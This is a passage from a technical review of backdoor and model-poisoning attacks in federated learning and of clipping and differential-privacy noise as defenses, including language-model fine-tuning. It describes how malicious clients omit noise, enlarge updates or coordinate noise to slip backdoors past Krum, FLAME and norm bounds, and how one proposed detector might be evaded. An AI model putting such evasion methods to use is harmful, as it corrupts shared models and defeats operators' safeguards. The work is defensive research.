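| Noise ($\sigma$) | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Noise multiplier | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| Backdoor accuracy without a defense | 92.0% | 94.4% | 87.0% |
| Backdoor accuracy with clipping and noise | 0.4% | 66.2% | 71.5% |

The defense stopped the backdoor on the simplest task but left it mostly intact on the others. When each attacker trained on only one of the four bars, backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.4% to 60.7%, which is still far from safe. The defense did better where the noise multiplier was higher, but those runs also used different tasks and networks, and Lian and colleagues report no runs with clipping alone. The results therefore measure the combined effect of clipping and noise at a realistic calibration, and how much the noise contributed is unknown.

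A large network may tolerate less noise than a small one. Lian and colleagues accepted noise of 0.005 for their small networks, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a deep image classifier with about 11 million parameters, by 16.1 percentage points. Noise of 0.002 lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, and 0.001 lowered it by 2.1. They had to go down to 0.0005, which lowered it by 0.8 points. The total norm of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so a noise level chosen for a small network can't simply be reused for a large one.

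Lian and colleagues' first attempt failed for a different reason. Many image classifiers use *batch normalization*, which rescales the signals inside the network using a running mean and a running variance. The model stores these values with its trained parameters, so a program can easily include them in the update. The first implementation did so, and noise of 0.001 lowered accuracy by 19.9 points on ResNet-18 and 35.9 on VGG-11, another image classifier. When they replayed a VGG-11 run with clipping and noise, they found negative running variances after 14 rounds.

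A variance must not become negative, because the network divides by its square root. Clipping alone can't make it negative, because shortening the change from one positive variance to another gives a value between the two, and an average of positive values is positive. Adding noise can make it negative, especially if the variance is small. For example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 per round adds up to a standard deviation of 0.0037 over 14 rounds if nothing corrects it, which is enough to push a variance of 0.002 below zero.

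Lian and colleagues fixed the problem by leaving the running statistics out of all clipping and noise calculations and averaging them separately. The correction also changed their conclusions about other defenses, lowering the attack's success against one and raising it against another. Experiments that add noise to networks with batch normalization should therefore report how they handle these statistics, because a faulty implementation can make the defense seem to harm the model more than it does. Averaging the statistics separately also leaves a new gap in the defense, because malicious clients can send false statistics that no threshold limits.

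### What noise adds to a good threshold

Sun and colleagues added noise at a threshold of 5, where clipping alone had failed, but not at 3, where it had worked. Their result shows that noise can partly make up for a loose threshold. Lowering the threshold to 3 solved the same problem more directly, because it reduced how far the attacker could push the model in one round, which noise doesn't do. Lycklama and colleagues likewise stopped backdoors on common inputs with a well-chosen threshold and no noise.

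Noise seems most likely to help where the operator can't lower the clipping threshold without suppressing the updates of honest clients with unusual data. Even there, it has to disrupt the backdoor before it disrupts the main task, and the experiments give little reason to expect this in general. Clipping stopped the word-prediction attack more readily than noise did, and noise alone against the attacks in FLAME ruined the model along with the backdoor. For an operator who wants only a defense, it makes sense to set the threshold first and add noise only if tests show a further benefit.

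An operator who needs differential privacy has to add noise in proportion to the clipping threshold, so a tight threshold reduces the noise required as well as limiting each client's influence. McMahan and colleagues found that their language model did well early in training with thresholds between 10 and 12.6 and noise between 0.006 and 0.0076. After 4,885 rounds, a threshold of 7.9 with noise of 0.0048 worked better for the next 6,000. The noise multiplier stayed the same, and so did the privacy loss per round. They made the change to improve accuracy, but it also lowered the limit on each client's influence by more than a fifth late in training, when backdoors are easiest to plant.

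## What a client-level privacy guarantee implies about poisoning

Adding enough noise for client-level differential privacy also limits poisoning. The privacy guarantee restricts how much any one client, malicious or not, can change the distribution of trained models.

DP-FedAvg's client-level guarantee covers model poisoning as well as data poisoning. The definition concerns a client's data, and a model poisoner can send an update that no data would produce, but the proof doesn't depend on how a client computes its update. It relies only on the threshold on the update's norm, the server's random selection of clients and the server's noise. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, therefore apply the guarantee to attackers with full control of their local models. Boosting an update doesn't raise the sensitivity,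 because the server clips the update afterwards. The guarantee fails if an attacker can influence the selection, because a device that gets into every round has far more influence than the calculated $\varepsilon$ allows for.

The limit applies to the probability of an outcome, such as the trained model containing a particular backdoor. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, one malicious client can raise a 1% chance of this outcome to at most 2.7%, whatever it sends.

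### Several malicious clients

The same reasoning extends to a group. Start with the honest clients' data $d_0$ and add malicious clients one at a time. Each addition multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ and then adds at most $\delta$. After $k$ additions,

$$\Pr[A(d_k) \in R] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(d_0) \in R] + \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta$$

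This property is called *group privacy*. The formula compares the poisoned run with one in which the malicious clients are absent. Comparing the poisoned run with one in which the same $k$ clients behave honestly requires removing $k$ honest clients and adding $k$ malicious ones, so $k$ in the formula becomes $2k$.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used this property to limit an attacker's success in centralized training, where the attacker changes $k$ training examples. They assign the attacker a cost, for example the model's average loss on inputs for which the attacker wants a particular answer. A low cost means a successful attack. If the cost is never negative and $\delta = 0$, its expected value $J$ satisfies

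$$J(\text{poisoned}) \ge e^{-k\varepsilon} J(\text{clean})$$

The proof relies on the expected cost being the integral, over all $a \ge 0$, of the probability that the cost exceeds $a$. Differential privacy limits how far each of these probabilities can fall, so it also limits how far the expected cost can fall. An attacker who wants to divide the expected cost by $\tau$ therefore has to change at least $\ln(\tau)/\varepsilon$ examples. A tenfold reduction takes at least 24 examples at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and at least 3 at $\varepsilon = 1$. When $\delta$ is above zero, the bound is weaker, and an attacker who changes enough examples might reduce the expected cost to zero. Xie and colleagues prove the corresponding results for clients.

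The factor $e^{k\varepsilon}$ grows very quickly. The table leaves out $\delta$, which would make the limits slightly weaker.

| Malicious clients | $\varepsilon$ | Factor $e^{k\varepsilon}$ | Limit on an outcome that had a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 1 | 22,000 | none |
| 10 | 2 | 490 million | none |
| 100 | 1 | $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ | none |

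The guarantee is useful against one malicious client at $\varepsilon = 1$ but sets no limit against ten at $\varepsilon = 2$. The last row represents 100 malicious phones in a million, or 0.01%, which is Shejwalkar and colleagues' realistic maximum. The guarantee can limit an outcome that would otherwise have a 1% probability only if $k\varepsilon$ is below 4.6, so 100 malicious phones would require an $\varepsilon$ below 0.046. By McMahan and colleagues' calculation, even a noise multiplier of 3 gives an $\varepsilon$ of 0.48 after 1,000 rounds, about ten times too high.

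The number $k$ counts all malicious clients in the population, not only those in one round. If the server selects 1,000 of a million phones per round and 100 of the million are malicious, it selects an average of 0.1 malicious phones per round, but the exponent still contains 100. Random selection has already lowered $\varepsilon$, so lowering $k$ as well would count its benefit twice. The limit from clipping depends on the number of attackers in each round, so it still restricts each step even where group privacy gives no limit on the outcome.

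An attack can fail even when the privacy guarantee is too weak to rule it out. Ma and colleagues attacked a private logistic regression with 317 training examples and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Under the theoretical bound, poisoning ten examples could have reduced the attacker's cost function by 63%, but their attack hardly reduced it. In all their tests, their best attack fell short of the bound. They suggest that stronger attacks may exist, or that the bound is loose because it ignores how the particular model learns.

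### Certified predictions

Xie and colleagues turn group privacy into a *certificate*, a proof that no attack by fewer than a certain number of clients can change the model's answer to a given input. Private training is random, so they define the answer as the class with the highest average confidence over many training runs. Let $F_A$ be the average confidence in the top class and $F_B$ that in the runner-up. With $\delta = 0$, $k$ malicious clients can divide $F_A$ by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$ and multiply $F_B$ by at most the same factor. The top class therefore stays on top if $F_A > e^{2k\varepsilon} F_B$. With $\delta$ included, the certificate covers every $k$ below

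$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{F_A(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{F_B(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}$$

Their main experiment with handwritten digits had 200 clients, of which the server selected 20 per round, and the model only had to distinguish zeros from ones. They certified the most attackers, about four, at $\varepsilon = 0.63$, where ordinary accuracy was 97%. With their $\delta$ of 0.0029, the formula certifies an input with confidences of 0.9 and 0.1 against one attacker, an input with 0.99 and 0.01 against three, and an input with complete certainty against four. At that privacy level, a better model could therefore increase the number of certified inputs, but no input could be certified against five attackers.

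More privacy doesn't always give a stronger certificate. A lower $\varepsilon$ raises $K$ for a given pair of confidences, but it requires more noise, which brings the confidences closer together. The $\varepsilon$ that gave a certificate against the most attackers was lower on the other tasks, about 0.15 for telling airplanes from birds and 0.22 for classifying the sentiment of tweets. It also depended on how clients' data differed, and Xie and colleagues could certify against fewer attackers when the data differed more.

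The certificate applies to the average prediction of many models, while a normal deployment trains one. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models to estimate the average confidences. By simple addition, releasing 1,000 models at $\varepsilon = 0.63$ each gives a total $\varepsilon$ of 630, which is too large to be a useful privacy guarantee. Using fewer models lowers the total but makes the estimate less certain. On the photographs, they could certify predictions against four attackers with 80% confidence at a total $\varepsilon$ of 10.15. An operator who trains and releases a single model gets the privacy guarantee but no certificate for that model's answers.

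Xie and colleagues also measured how well actual attacks worked, including backdoors, false labels and boosted updates. Their lower bound on the attacker's cost was close to the measured cost when there were few attackers, but far below it when there were many. Boosting updates by a factor of 50 or 100 made little difference, which they attribute to the server's clipping.

On the digits, at similar values of $\varepsilon$, client-level privacy certified robustness against attackers holding roughly 1,250 poisoned examples in total, compared with about 12 for privacy that protects single examples. The comparison is approximate because the two experiments had different numbers of clients.

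Certificates can also come from other sources of randomness. *CRFL*, an earlier method that Xie and colleagues discuss, clips the combined model's parameters and adds noise to them, and its certificate doesn't rely on differential privacy. Another method trains several hundred global models on different subsets of clients and takes a majority vote. A malicious client affects only the models whose subsets include it.

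### Noise that a malicious client can omit

All of these client-level guarantees assume that the server clips the updates and adds the noise. In many systems described as differentially private, the clients do both, usually by clipping the gradient of each training example and adding noise during local training. This protects single examples from a curious server, but a model poisoner can skip both steps, and the guarantees then no longer limit its influence.

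Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, compared central and local differential privacy with norm bounding and weak differential privacy. In the paper, *central* privacy protects whole clients with noise that the server adds, and *local* privacy protects single examples with noise that the clients add, so an $\varepsilon$ of 3 means different things in the two cases.

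They used four tasks, each with one attacker in every round for 300 rounds:

- **Digits:** 2,400 clients, with 24 per round. The attacker wanted images with one white pixel in a corner read as zeros.
- **CIFAR-10:** 100 clients, with 10 per round. The attacker wanted red cars classified as cats.
- **Tweets:** about 660,000 accounts, with roughly 100 per round. The attacker wanted tweets containing "I feel great" classified as negative.
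- **Reddit:** 51,548 users, with about 10 per round. The attacker chose the last word of three sentences about London.

Each cell gives backdoor accuracy first and ordinary accuracy second, both in percent. A dash means that they state no figure.

| Defense | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Tweets | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 / 92 | 90 / 84 | 95 / 80 | 78–83 / 19 |
| Norm bounding | 37 / 90 | 26 / unchanged | 43 / unchanged | 60–70 / 20 |
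| Weak differential privacy | 16 / 90 | 14 / – | 35 / – | 55–60 / 17 |
| Local differential privacy | 10 / 62 | 10 / 67 | 20 / 58 | 43–55 / 15 |
| Central differential privacy | 6 / 78 | 8 / 78 | 15 / 55 | 39–50 / 16 |

The norm bounds were 5 for the digits, 10 for CIFAR-10 and Reddit, and 15 for the tweets. In the last two rows, $\varepsilon$ was between 1.2 and 3.

Naseri and colleagues conclude that both forms of differential privacy defend better than norm bounding and weak differential privacy. Central differential privacy had the lowest backdoor accuracy on every task, but it also greatly reduced ordinary accuracy on three of them. On the tweets, ordinary accuracy was 55%, barely better than guessing between positive and negative.

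The comparison also depends on the threshold. When Naseri and colleagues lowered the norm bound from 5 to 3 in the digit task, backdoor accuracy fell to 7% and ordinary accuracy stayed at about 90%. Central privacy reduced backdoor accuracy by only one more percentage point, and its ordinary accuracy was 12 points lower. With weaker privacy, at $\varepsilon = 8$, backdoor accuracy was 38% and ordinary accuracy 83%, so it stopped the backdoor no better than the threshold of 5 and reduced ordinary accuracy more. For an operator who wants only to stop this backdoor, the threshold of 3 is the best of these options.

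Naseri and colleagues report only one clipping threshold for each of the other tasks, so a tighter one might have closed much of the gap there too. Central differential privacy combines clipping with noise, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

These results also don't confirm the group-privacy argument. The stated $\varepsilon$ depends on the server selecting clients at random, but the experiment placed an attacker in every round. If one client attacked 300 times, its real $\varepsilon$ was much higher than 3. If 300 different clients attacked once each, the group size $k$ was 300. In both cases, the defense worked in the experiment, but the theorem could not have guaranteed that it would.

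In a second series of tests, 100 clients took part in every round of the digit task, and ten of them were malicious. Central privacy at $\varepsilon = 3$ reduced backdoor accuracy from 67% to 20% and ordinary accuracy from 98% to 82%. At that $\varepsilon$, group privacy allows ten clients to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion. The defense therefore worked reasonably well even though the guarantee set no meaningful limit on the ten clients' influence.

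In the same series of experiments, when attackers omitted the noise that local privacy requires, backdoor accuracy rose above its level without any defense. Naseri and colleagues explain that private training restricts the solutions honest clients can find, so a client that ignores the restriction can have more influence. When the attackers added the noise too, local privacy weakened the backdoor. With 30 attackers among the 100 clients in the digit task, it reduced backdoor accuracy from 97% to 35%, but it also reduced ordinary accuracy from 96% to about 70%.

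Unlike norm bounding, differential privacy can also make it much harder for a malicious client to tell which photographs were in the training data. Naseri and colleagues tested this with four clients training on CIFAR-100, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The client's strongest attack was right 75% of the time without a defense, 74% with norm bounding and 71% with weak differential privacy. Central privacy at $\varepsilon = 5.8$ reduced this to 52%, but also lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by 13 points. The case for full differential privacy is therefore much stronger when the operator needs privacy anyway.

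### How noisy honest updates help an attacker

*Towards the Robustness of Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Qi, Wang and Huang, 2024) concludes that differentially private federated learning is not inherently robust. In its experiments, 100 clients, 15% of them malicious, trained an image classifier, and the clients added the noise. The table shows backdoor accuracy when the server took a plain average.

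| What the clients do | MNIST digits | FEMNIST characters | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No client adds noise | 99.8% | 100% | 96.4% |
| All clients add noise | 14.5% | 3.1% | 16.8% |
| Malicious clients omit the noise | 17.1% | 2.4% | 53.6% |
| Malicious clients omit the noise and enlarge their updates | 99.8% | 98.2% | 100% |

The last attack works because the added noise gives honest updates very large norms. Suppose each client clips its update to norm 1 and then adds noise with a total norm of 100. A malicious client can send an update of norm 100 with no noise, and its length will look normal. If all 100 clients take part and the 15 attackers send the same vector, they shift the average by 15. The 85 honest updates contribute at most 0.85 of real training signal. Their noise is independent and partly cancels, leaving noise of norm about 9 in the average, mostly in directions unrelated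 to the attack.

Norm bounding at the server can't correct this without damaging training. A threshold of 100 lets the whole attack through, while a threshold of 1 shrinks the useful part of each honest client's update to about 0.01. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, norm bounding left backdoor accuracy at 67% on MNIST, 91% on FEMNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10%, the same as guessing at random among ten classes.

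The result contradicts the claim that any differentially private system resists poisoning, but not the argument for having the server add the noise. If honest clients send updates without noise, the server can clip every update to norm 1 and then add noise to the average. Each attacker in the example can then shift the average by at most 0.01, and 15 attackers by at most 0.15. Qi and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, so their conclusion is broader than their evidence.

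### Conflicts with robust aggregation

Noise added by clients also weakens defenses that look for unusual updates. *Krum*, a method from Blanchard and colleagues, keeps only the update closest to the others. Qi and colleagues found that with Krum, the backdoor still succeeded 83% of the time on MNIST and 100% on FEMNIST. The success rate was near 100% on all three tasks with a version that averages several close updates. Taking the median of each parameter gave rates of 18% on MNIST, 62% on FEMNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The noise scatters the honest updates, while malicious updates without noise stay close together, so a method that selects central updates can pick the malicious ones.

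Qi and colleagues propose a different test that averages the entries of each update. Independent noise averages out to nearly zero over millions of entries, but an enlarged malicious update usually doesn't. The server sorts the updates into two groups by their averages and discards the group with the higher averages. The test reduced backdoor accuracy to between 0.4% and 2.5% and kept ordinary accuracy within about three points of a run in which the server knew which clients were malicious. However, an attacker who knows the test could probably evade it by subtracting the average from every entry, which would hardly change a long update.

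Malicious clients can also use noise to hide from defenses. In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained with 30 clients per round, 20% of them malicious, and clients again added noise to protect single examples. They tested three attacks against six defenses, including Krum and FLAME. Attackers who followed the privacy rules reached an average backdoor accuracy of 57.5%. Those who omitted the noise reached 51.9%, because several of the defenses could recognize them. Those who coordinated their noise, so that it disguised their separate updates but only slightly weakened the combined effect, reached 90.3%.

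Malicious updates are hard to detect once noise is added because the noise largely determines the distances and angles between updates. Suppose two updates each consist of a signal of norm 1 and independent noise of norm 100. The distance between them is about 141.42 if the signals are identical and about 141.44 if they point in opposite directions. Random variation in the noise is much larger than this difference, and the angle between the updates is close to 90 degrees in both cases. When Li and colleagues measured distances and angles in an experiment, noise largely erased the differences between malicious and honest updates.

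Their results also cast doubt on client-side noise as a defense by itself. When every client followed the rules and there was no other defense, backdoor accuracy on MNIST was 97% at $\varepsilon = 5$. At $\varepsilon = 1$ it was still 77%, and ordinary accuracy had fallen from 89% to 79%. Qi and colleagues found much lower backdoor accuracy when attackers followed the rules, so the benefit evidently depends on the amount of noise, the network and the attack.

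Li and colleagues added server noise on top of the clients' noise. Backdoor accuracy fell from 99.9% to 42.5%, but ordinary accuracy also fell, from 88% to 11%. Honest updates carried both layers of noise in this test, so it provides little evidence about systems where only the server adds noise. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attack would have no client noise to imitate in such systems.

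When only the server adds noise, a robust aggregator can compare updates without noise, but differential privacy still requires noise scaled to the aggregator's sensitivity, the most that one client can change its output. With 100 clients and a clipping threshold of 1, adding one client changes the sum divided by 100 by at most 0.01. That client could also make Krum select a different update pointing in the opposite direction, which could change the result by as much as 2. In the worst case, Krum would therefore require 200 times as much noise for the same guarantee in each round.

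Xie and colleagues argue that their certificates remain valid when the operator adds other defenses, because further processing of a private result can't weaken its privacy. This holds for steps that come after the noise and use no more of the clients' data, such as pruning the finished model, but not for a filter that chooses among the updates before the server averages them, as FLAME's does. One client's update may determine which other updates such a filter keeps, so an operator who adds one to DP-FedAvg has to recalculate the sensitivity before relying on the old $\varepsilon$ for either privacy or robustness.

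## The cost in accuracy

Clipping and noise also affect what the model learns from honest clients. Clipping biases the average because it shortens long updates and leaves short ones unchanged. Noise adds random error that averages to zero. Averaging more clients reduces the error from noise but not the bias from clipping.

### Bias and noise in one average

Suppose four honest clients train a model with one parameter and send the updates −1, −1, −1 and +4. The fourth update may be larger because the current model fits that client's data badly. The mean is 0.25, so the parameter should rise slightly. With a clipping threshold of 1, the server shortens +4 to +1, and the mean becomes −0.5. The parameter then moves in the wrong direction, by twice the correct distance.

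A higher threshold reduces the bias but requires more noise for the same privacy. As Das and colleagues point out, the variance of the noise grows with the square of the threshold. With $n$ clients, $d$ parameters, threshold $C$ and noise multiplier $z$, the expected squared error of the average is

$$\|\text{bias}\|_2^2 + d\left(\frac{zC}{n}\right)^2$$

The table applies this formula to the example with $z = 1$, first for the four clients and then for 1,000 clients in the same proportions. Each error is the square root of the formula's value.

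| Threshold | Average after clipping | Bias | Noise with 4 clients | Error with 4 clients | Error with 1,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 2 | −0.25 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.004 |

With four clients, the best of these thresholds is 2, and even then the error is almost three times the mean the server is estimating. With 1,000 clients, the noise hardly matters, and the best threshold is the one that clips nothing.

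Real networks have far more parameters, which increases the noise term and favors lower thresholds. Andrew and colleagues tried five fixed thresholds, covering the range of norms of honest clients' updates, on each of six tasks. In the runs with noise, the best threshold was always the middle one or lower.

### When clipping does little harm

Let $\alpha_i$ be the factor by which clipping multiplies client $i$'s update. If this factor is 0.5 for every client, the clipped average is half the true one and points in the same direction, so the server can compensate with a higher learning rate. The harmful bias comes from differences between the factors, which are 1, 1, 1 and 0.25 in the example with a threshold of 1.

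Zhang and colleagues made this precise for neural networks and other models whose loss can have many low points. They bound the average squared norm of the gradient during training, which is small when the model has little left to gain from further small changes. The bound adds up the usual terms for FedAvg, a term for noise and two terms for clipping. The main clipping term is

$$\frac{4G^2}{TN}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|\alpha_i^t - \tilde\alpha_i^t| + |\tilde\alpha_i^t - \bar\alpha^t|\,\bigr]$$

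where $G$ is the largest gradient norm, $T$ the number of rounds and $N$ the number of clients. $\tilde\alpha_i^t$ is the factor for client $i$'s expected update in round $t$, and $\bar\alpha^t$ is the average of these factors. The first difference comes from the random choice of examples in local training, and it disappears if clients use all their data at every step. The second comes from differences between clients, and more local computation doesn't remove it.

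Both terms vanish if the threshold is above every update's norm. Then only the noise adds to the bound, which with the best settings is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d}/(N\varepsilon)$. Halving either $\varepsilon$ or the number of clients $N$ therefore roughly doubles the bound. The actual loss may be much smaller, since this is an upper bound.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the accuracy lost to clipping and to noise separately, with 1,920 clients, 80 of whom took part in each round. They set the clipping threshold to half the average norm of honest updates. The table gives the loss from clipping in percentage points, and then the further loss from noise at $\varepsilon = 1.5$. Negative numbers are gains.

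| Network | Digits: clipping | Digits: noise | CIFAR-10: clipping | CIFAR-10: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 1.84 | 0.29 | 7.39 | 0.90 |
| AlexNet (7 layers) | 1.47 | 0.16 | 4.83 | −0.18 |
| MobileNetV2 (24 layers) | 0.35 | 1.62 | – | – |
| ResNet-18 (18 layers) | −0.15 | 3.76 (at $\varepsilon = 5$) | 0.53 | 5.15 |

Clipping reduced accuracy most in the networks that noise affected least. Zhang and colleagues found that clients training ResNet-18 sent updates of similar length, while the lengths varied more with AlexNet. Clipping also reduced accuracy more when clients had dissimilar data. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, it lowered AlexNet's accuracy by 4.83 points when clients had similar data and 7.30 when they didn't, compared with 0.53 and 1.55 for ResNet-18.

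The losses from noise have been attributed to the networks' size and depth. Size alone doesn't explain them, because MobileNetV2 lost more accuracy than AlexNet despite having fewer parameters. The two networks that lost the most also normally use batch normalization, and Lian and colleagues showed that noise can corrupt its running statistics. Some of the loss may therefore come from the implementation.

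An operator would probably lose less accuracy to clipping than Zhang and colleagues reported, because they kept the learning rates the same with and without clipping. When Andrew and colleagues retuned the server learning rate, clipping without noise improved the results on three of six tasks and made them slightly worse on two.

Clipping can improve a model because FedAvg is biased when clients take many local steps. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, three clients have losses that are lowest at 4, 0.5 and −1/6, but the third client's loss rises so steeply that the combined loss is lowest at 0. If each client trains all the way to its own minimum, FedAvg settles at the mean of the three, 1.44. Clipping at 1 limits the first client's influence, and the model settles at 0.67. With only one local step per round, FedAvg reaches 0 without clipping, and clipping moves the result to 0.5.

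### More clients for the same accuracy

With enough clients, the operator can get privacy mostly by using more computation instead of giving up accuracy. McMahan and colleagues reported the following results for their next-word model after 5,000 rounds, with 763,430 users in total.

| Noise ($\sigma$) | Threshold | Clients per round | $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | no guarantee | 17.62% |
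| 0.003 | 15 | 5,000 | 4.6 | 17.49% |
| 0.006 | 10 | 1,667 | 2.3 | 17.04% |
| 0.012 | 15 | 1,250 | 2.0 | 16.33% |

At $\varepsilon = 4.6$, the model lost only 0.13 percentage points of accuracy. McMahan and colleagues had seen accuracy fall 2.5 points from training on a different collection of text. But the private model needed about 60 times the computation to match the ordinary one. The ordinary model reached 17.5% in 4,120 rounds with 100 clients each, or 412,000 client updates, while the private one needed 4,980 rounds with 5,000 clients each, or 24.9 million. The private accuracies are estimates from runs with the same noise but only 100 clients per round.

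Geyer and colleagues studied smaller populations of clients. They gave each client 600 MNIST images, usually of only two different digits, and stopped training when they had used up a privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 8$.

| Clients | Average clients per round | Rounds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, no privacy | 100 | 380 | 97% |
| 100 | 50 | 11 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 220 | 54 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 508 | 412 | 96% |

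The smallest private run selected half of all clients in each round, so it used up its privacy budget after 11 rounds, long before the model had finished learning. Geyer and colleagues note that 78% accuracy is still far better than a client could achieve alone, which might make the method worthwhile for a few hundred hospitals. The larger runs reused the same images, so they show the benefit of more clients but not of more varied data. The clipping threshold is a median computed without privacy protection, so the true privacy loss is somewhat higher than stated.

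Andrew and colleagues estimated how many clients per round each of their tasks would need at $\varepsilon = 5$, if a million clients were available and the operator accepted a relative loss of up to 5%.

| Task | Noise multiplier tolerated with 100 clients | Clients per round needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare | 0.10 | 570 |
| Handwritten characters | 0.10 | 573 |
| Reconstructing handwritten characters | 0.03 | 2,290 |
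| CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 2,350 |
| Both Stack Overflow tasks | 0.01 | 8,550 |

Like McMahan and colleagues, they tested the noise with few clients and calculated how many clients the guarantee would require. These figures are projections because none of the data sets has a million clients. All but the last are within the range of 50 to 5,000 devices that a typical phone application uses per round.

A simulation at Apple supports the projections for a small model. In *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*, Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025) trained a model that chooses which app should handle a spoken request. Its accuracy was 85.6% with ordinary training and 85.2% at $\varepsilon = 2$ with 10,000 simulated devices per round. With 1,000 devices, it fell to 83%. Both noise and a smaller amount of data contributed to that drop, because both private runs lasted 500 rounds and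 the one with fewer devices used a tenth as much data.

Other recent results are much worse. *Federated Learning With Individualized Privacy Through Client Sampling* (2025) assigned its clients to three privacy levels, $\varepsilon = 1$, $2$ and $3$. Its models did no better than random guessing on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

### Fine-tuning language models

Federated fine-tuning of language models with client-level privacy still loses a lot of accuracy when there are few clients. Mehmood and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama with 1,000 clients on three tasks: classifying sentiment, deciding whether a passage answers a question, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows their method's accuracy when it chose the starting threshold privately.

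| Task | $\varepsilon = 2$ | $\varepsilon = 4$ | $\varepsilon = 8$ | No privacy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 67.7% | 78.1% | 86.4% | 92.3% | 50% |
| Answers a question | 59.1% | 62.5% | 67.9% | 83.2% | 50% |
| Follows from a sentence | – | 46.3% | – | 76.6% | 33% |

Some of the loss comes from the choice of threshold. At $\varepsilon = 4$, the best starting threshold found without privacy raised accuracy to 86.8% on sentiment and 71.5% on questions, but only to 48.4% on the hardest task. A better threshold would therefore recover much of the loss on sentiment but very little on the hardest task.

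Results for private fine-tuning often look better because they protect single examples rather than whole clients. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021) reached 87.8% on the sentence task at $\varepsilon = 6.7$, compared with 90.2% without privacy. They used a different model and a weaker guarantee, but protecting examples instead of clients probably matters more. The task has about 390,000 training examples, and hiding one of them takes far less noise than hiding one client in 1,000. *DP-SelFT* (2026) reports that private fine-tuning often loses substantial accuracy even when it protects only single examples.

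Language models trained with differential privacy also depend on very large batches. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) gives an expected batch size of about 500,000 for VaultGemma, which Google trained this way. In client-level training, batch size corresponds to the number of clients per round, and few systems could gather half a million phones for each round. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) finds that choosing model size, batch size and training length well can cut computation by a factor of 5 to 100 at similar privacy and accuracy. That would help a data center more than a federation with a fixed number of clients.

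Another way to reduce the noise is to train fewer parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a large weight matrix and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and a rank of 8, this reduces about a million trainable parameters to 16,384, so the total norm of the noise is one-eighth as large. However, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models*, show that noise in both matrices multiplies:

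$$(B + N_B)(A + N_A) = BA + BN_A + N_BA + N_BN_A$$

When the noise doubles, the two middle terms double but the last term quadruples. With enough noise, training with LoRA can therefore disturb the model more than training the full matrix. Liu and colleagues remove the last term by training $A$ and $B$ in alternate steps. Their method also smooths the gradients, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ it beat the best earlier method by 16.8 points on one image task. In their setup, clients add the noise to protect individual examples, but the algebra is the same when the server adds it.

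In *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025) have clients send scores instead of model updates. The server uses a language model to write sample texts, and each client scores how closely the samples resemble its own data. The client clips its list of scores to norm 1 and adds noise. The server uses the scores to improve the samples, then trains the final model on them. The list is much shorter than a model update, so the noise reduces accuracy less.

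Hou and colleagues compared private federated learning with training on synthetic texts, using biology abstracts and client-level privacy at $\varepsilon = 1$. They measured the gap in next-word accuracy between a model that learns nothing from clients and one trained without privacy. The best private federated learning methods closed 10% of this gap, and the synthetic texts closed 68%. An operator who needs strong privacy for a language model may therefore get better accuracy from synthetic texts than from federated averaging.

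### Costs of the defense and costs of privacy

In McMahan and colleagues' results, a clipping threshold of 15 with noise of 0.003 lowers accuracy by about 0.13 points. These settings give only weak differential privacy with 100 clients per round, but they give $\varepsilon = 4.6$ with 5,000. Beyond the accuracy lost to the defense, the stronger privacy guarantee therefore requires 50 times as many clients per round.

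An operator who can't add clients has to add noise instead. If 30 banks train a model with a million parameters at a noise multiplier of 1, the noise in the average has a norm of about 33 times the clipping threshold. Clipping limits each bank's update to that threshold, so the noise would overwhelm the training signal. If the banks clipped without adding noise, they would lose accuracy only from the clipping bias.

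That bias can also be smaller when the operator doesn't need privacy. Raising the threshold then doesn't increase the noise, so the operator can set it high enough to clip few honest updates, as long as it still stops the attack. In Naseri and colleagues' digit task, a tight threshold alone stopped the backdoor and reduced accuracy much less than full client-level privacy did.

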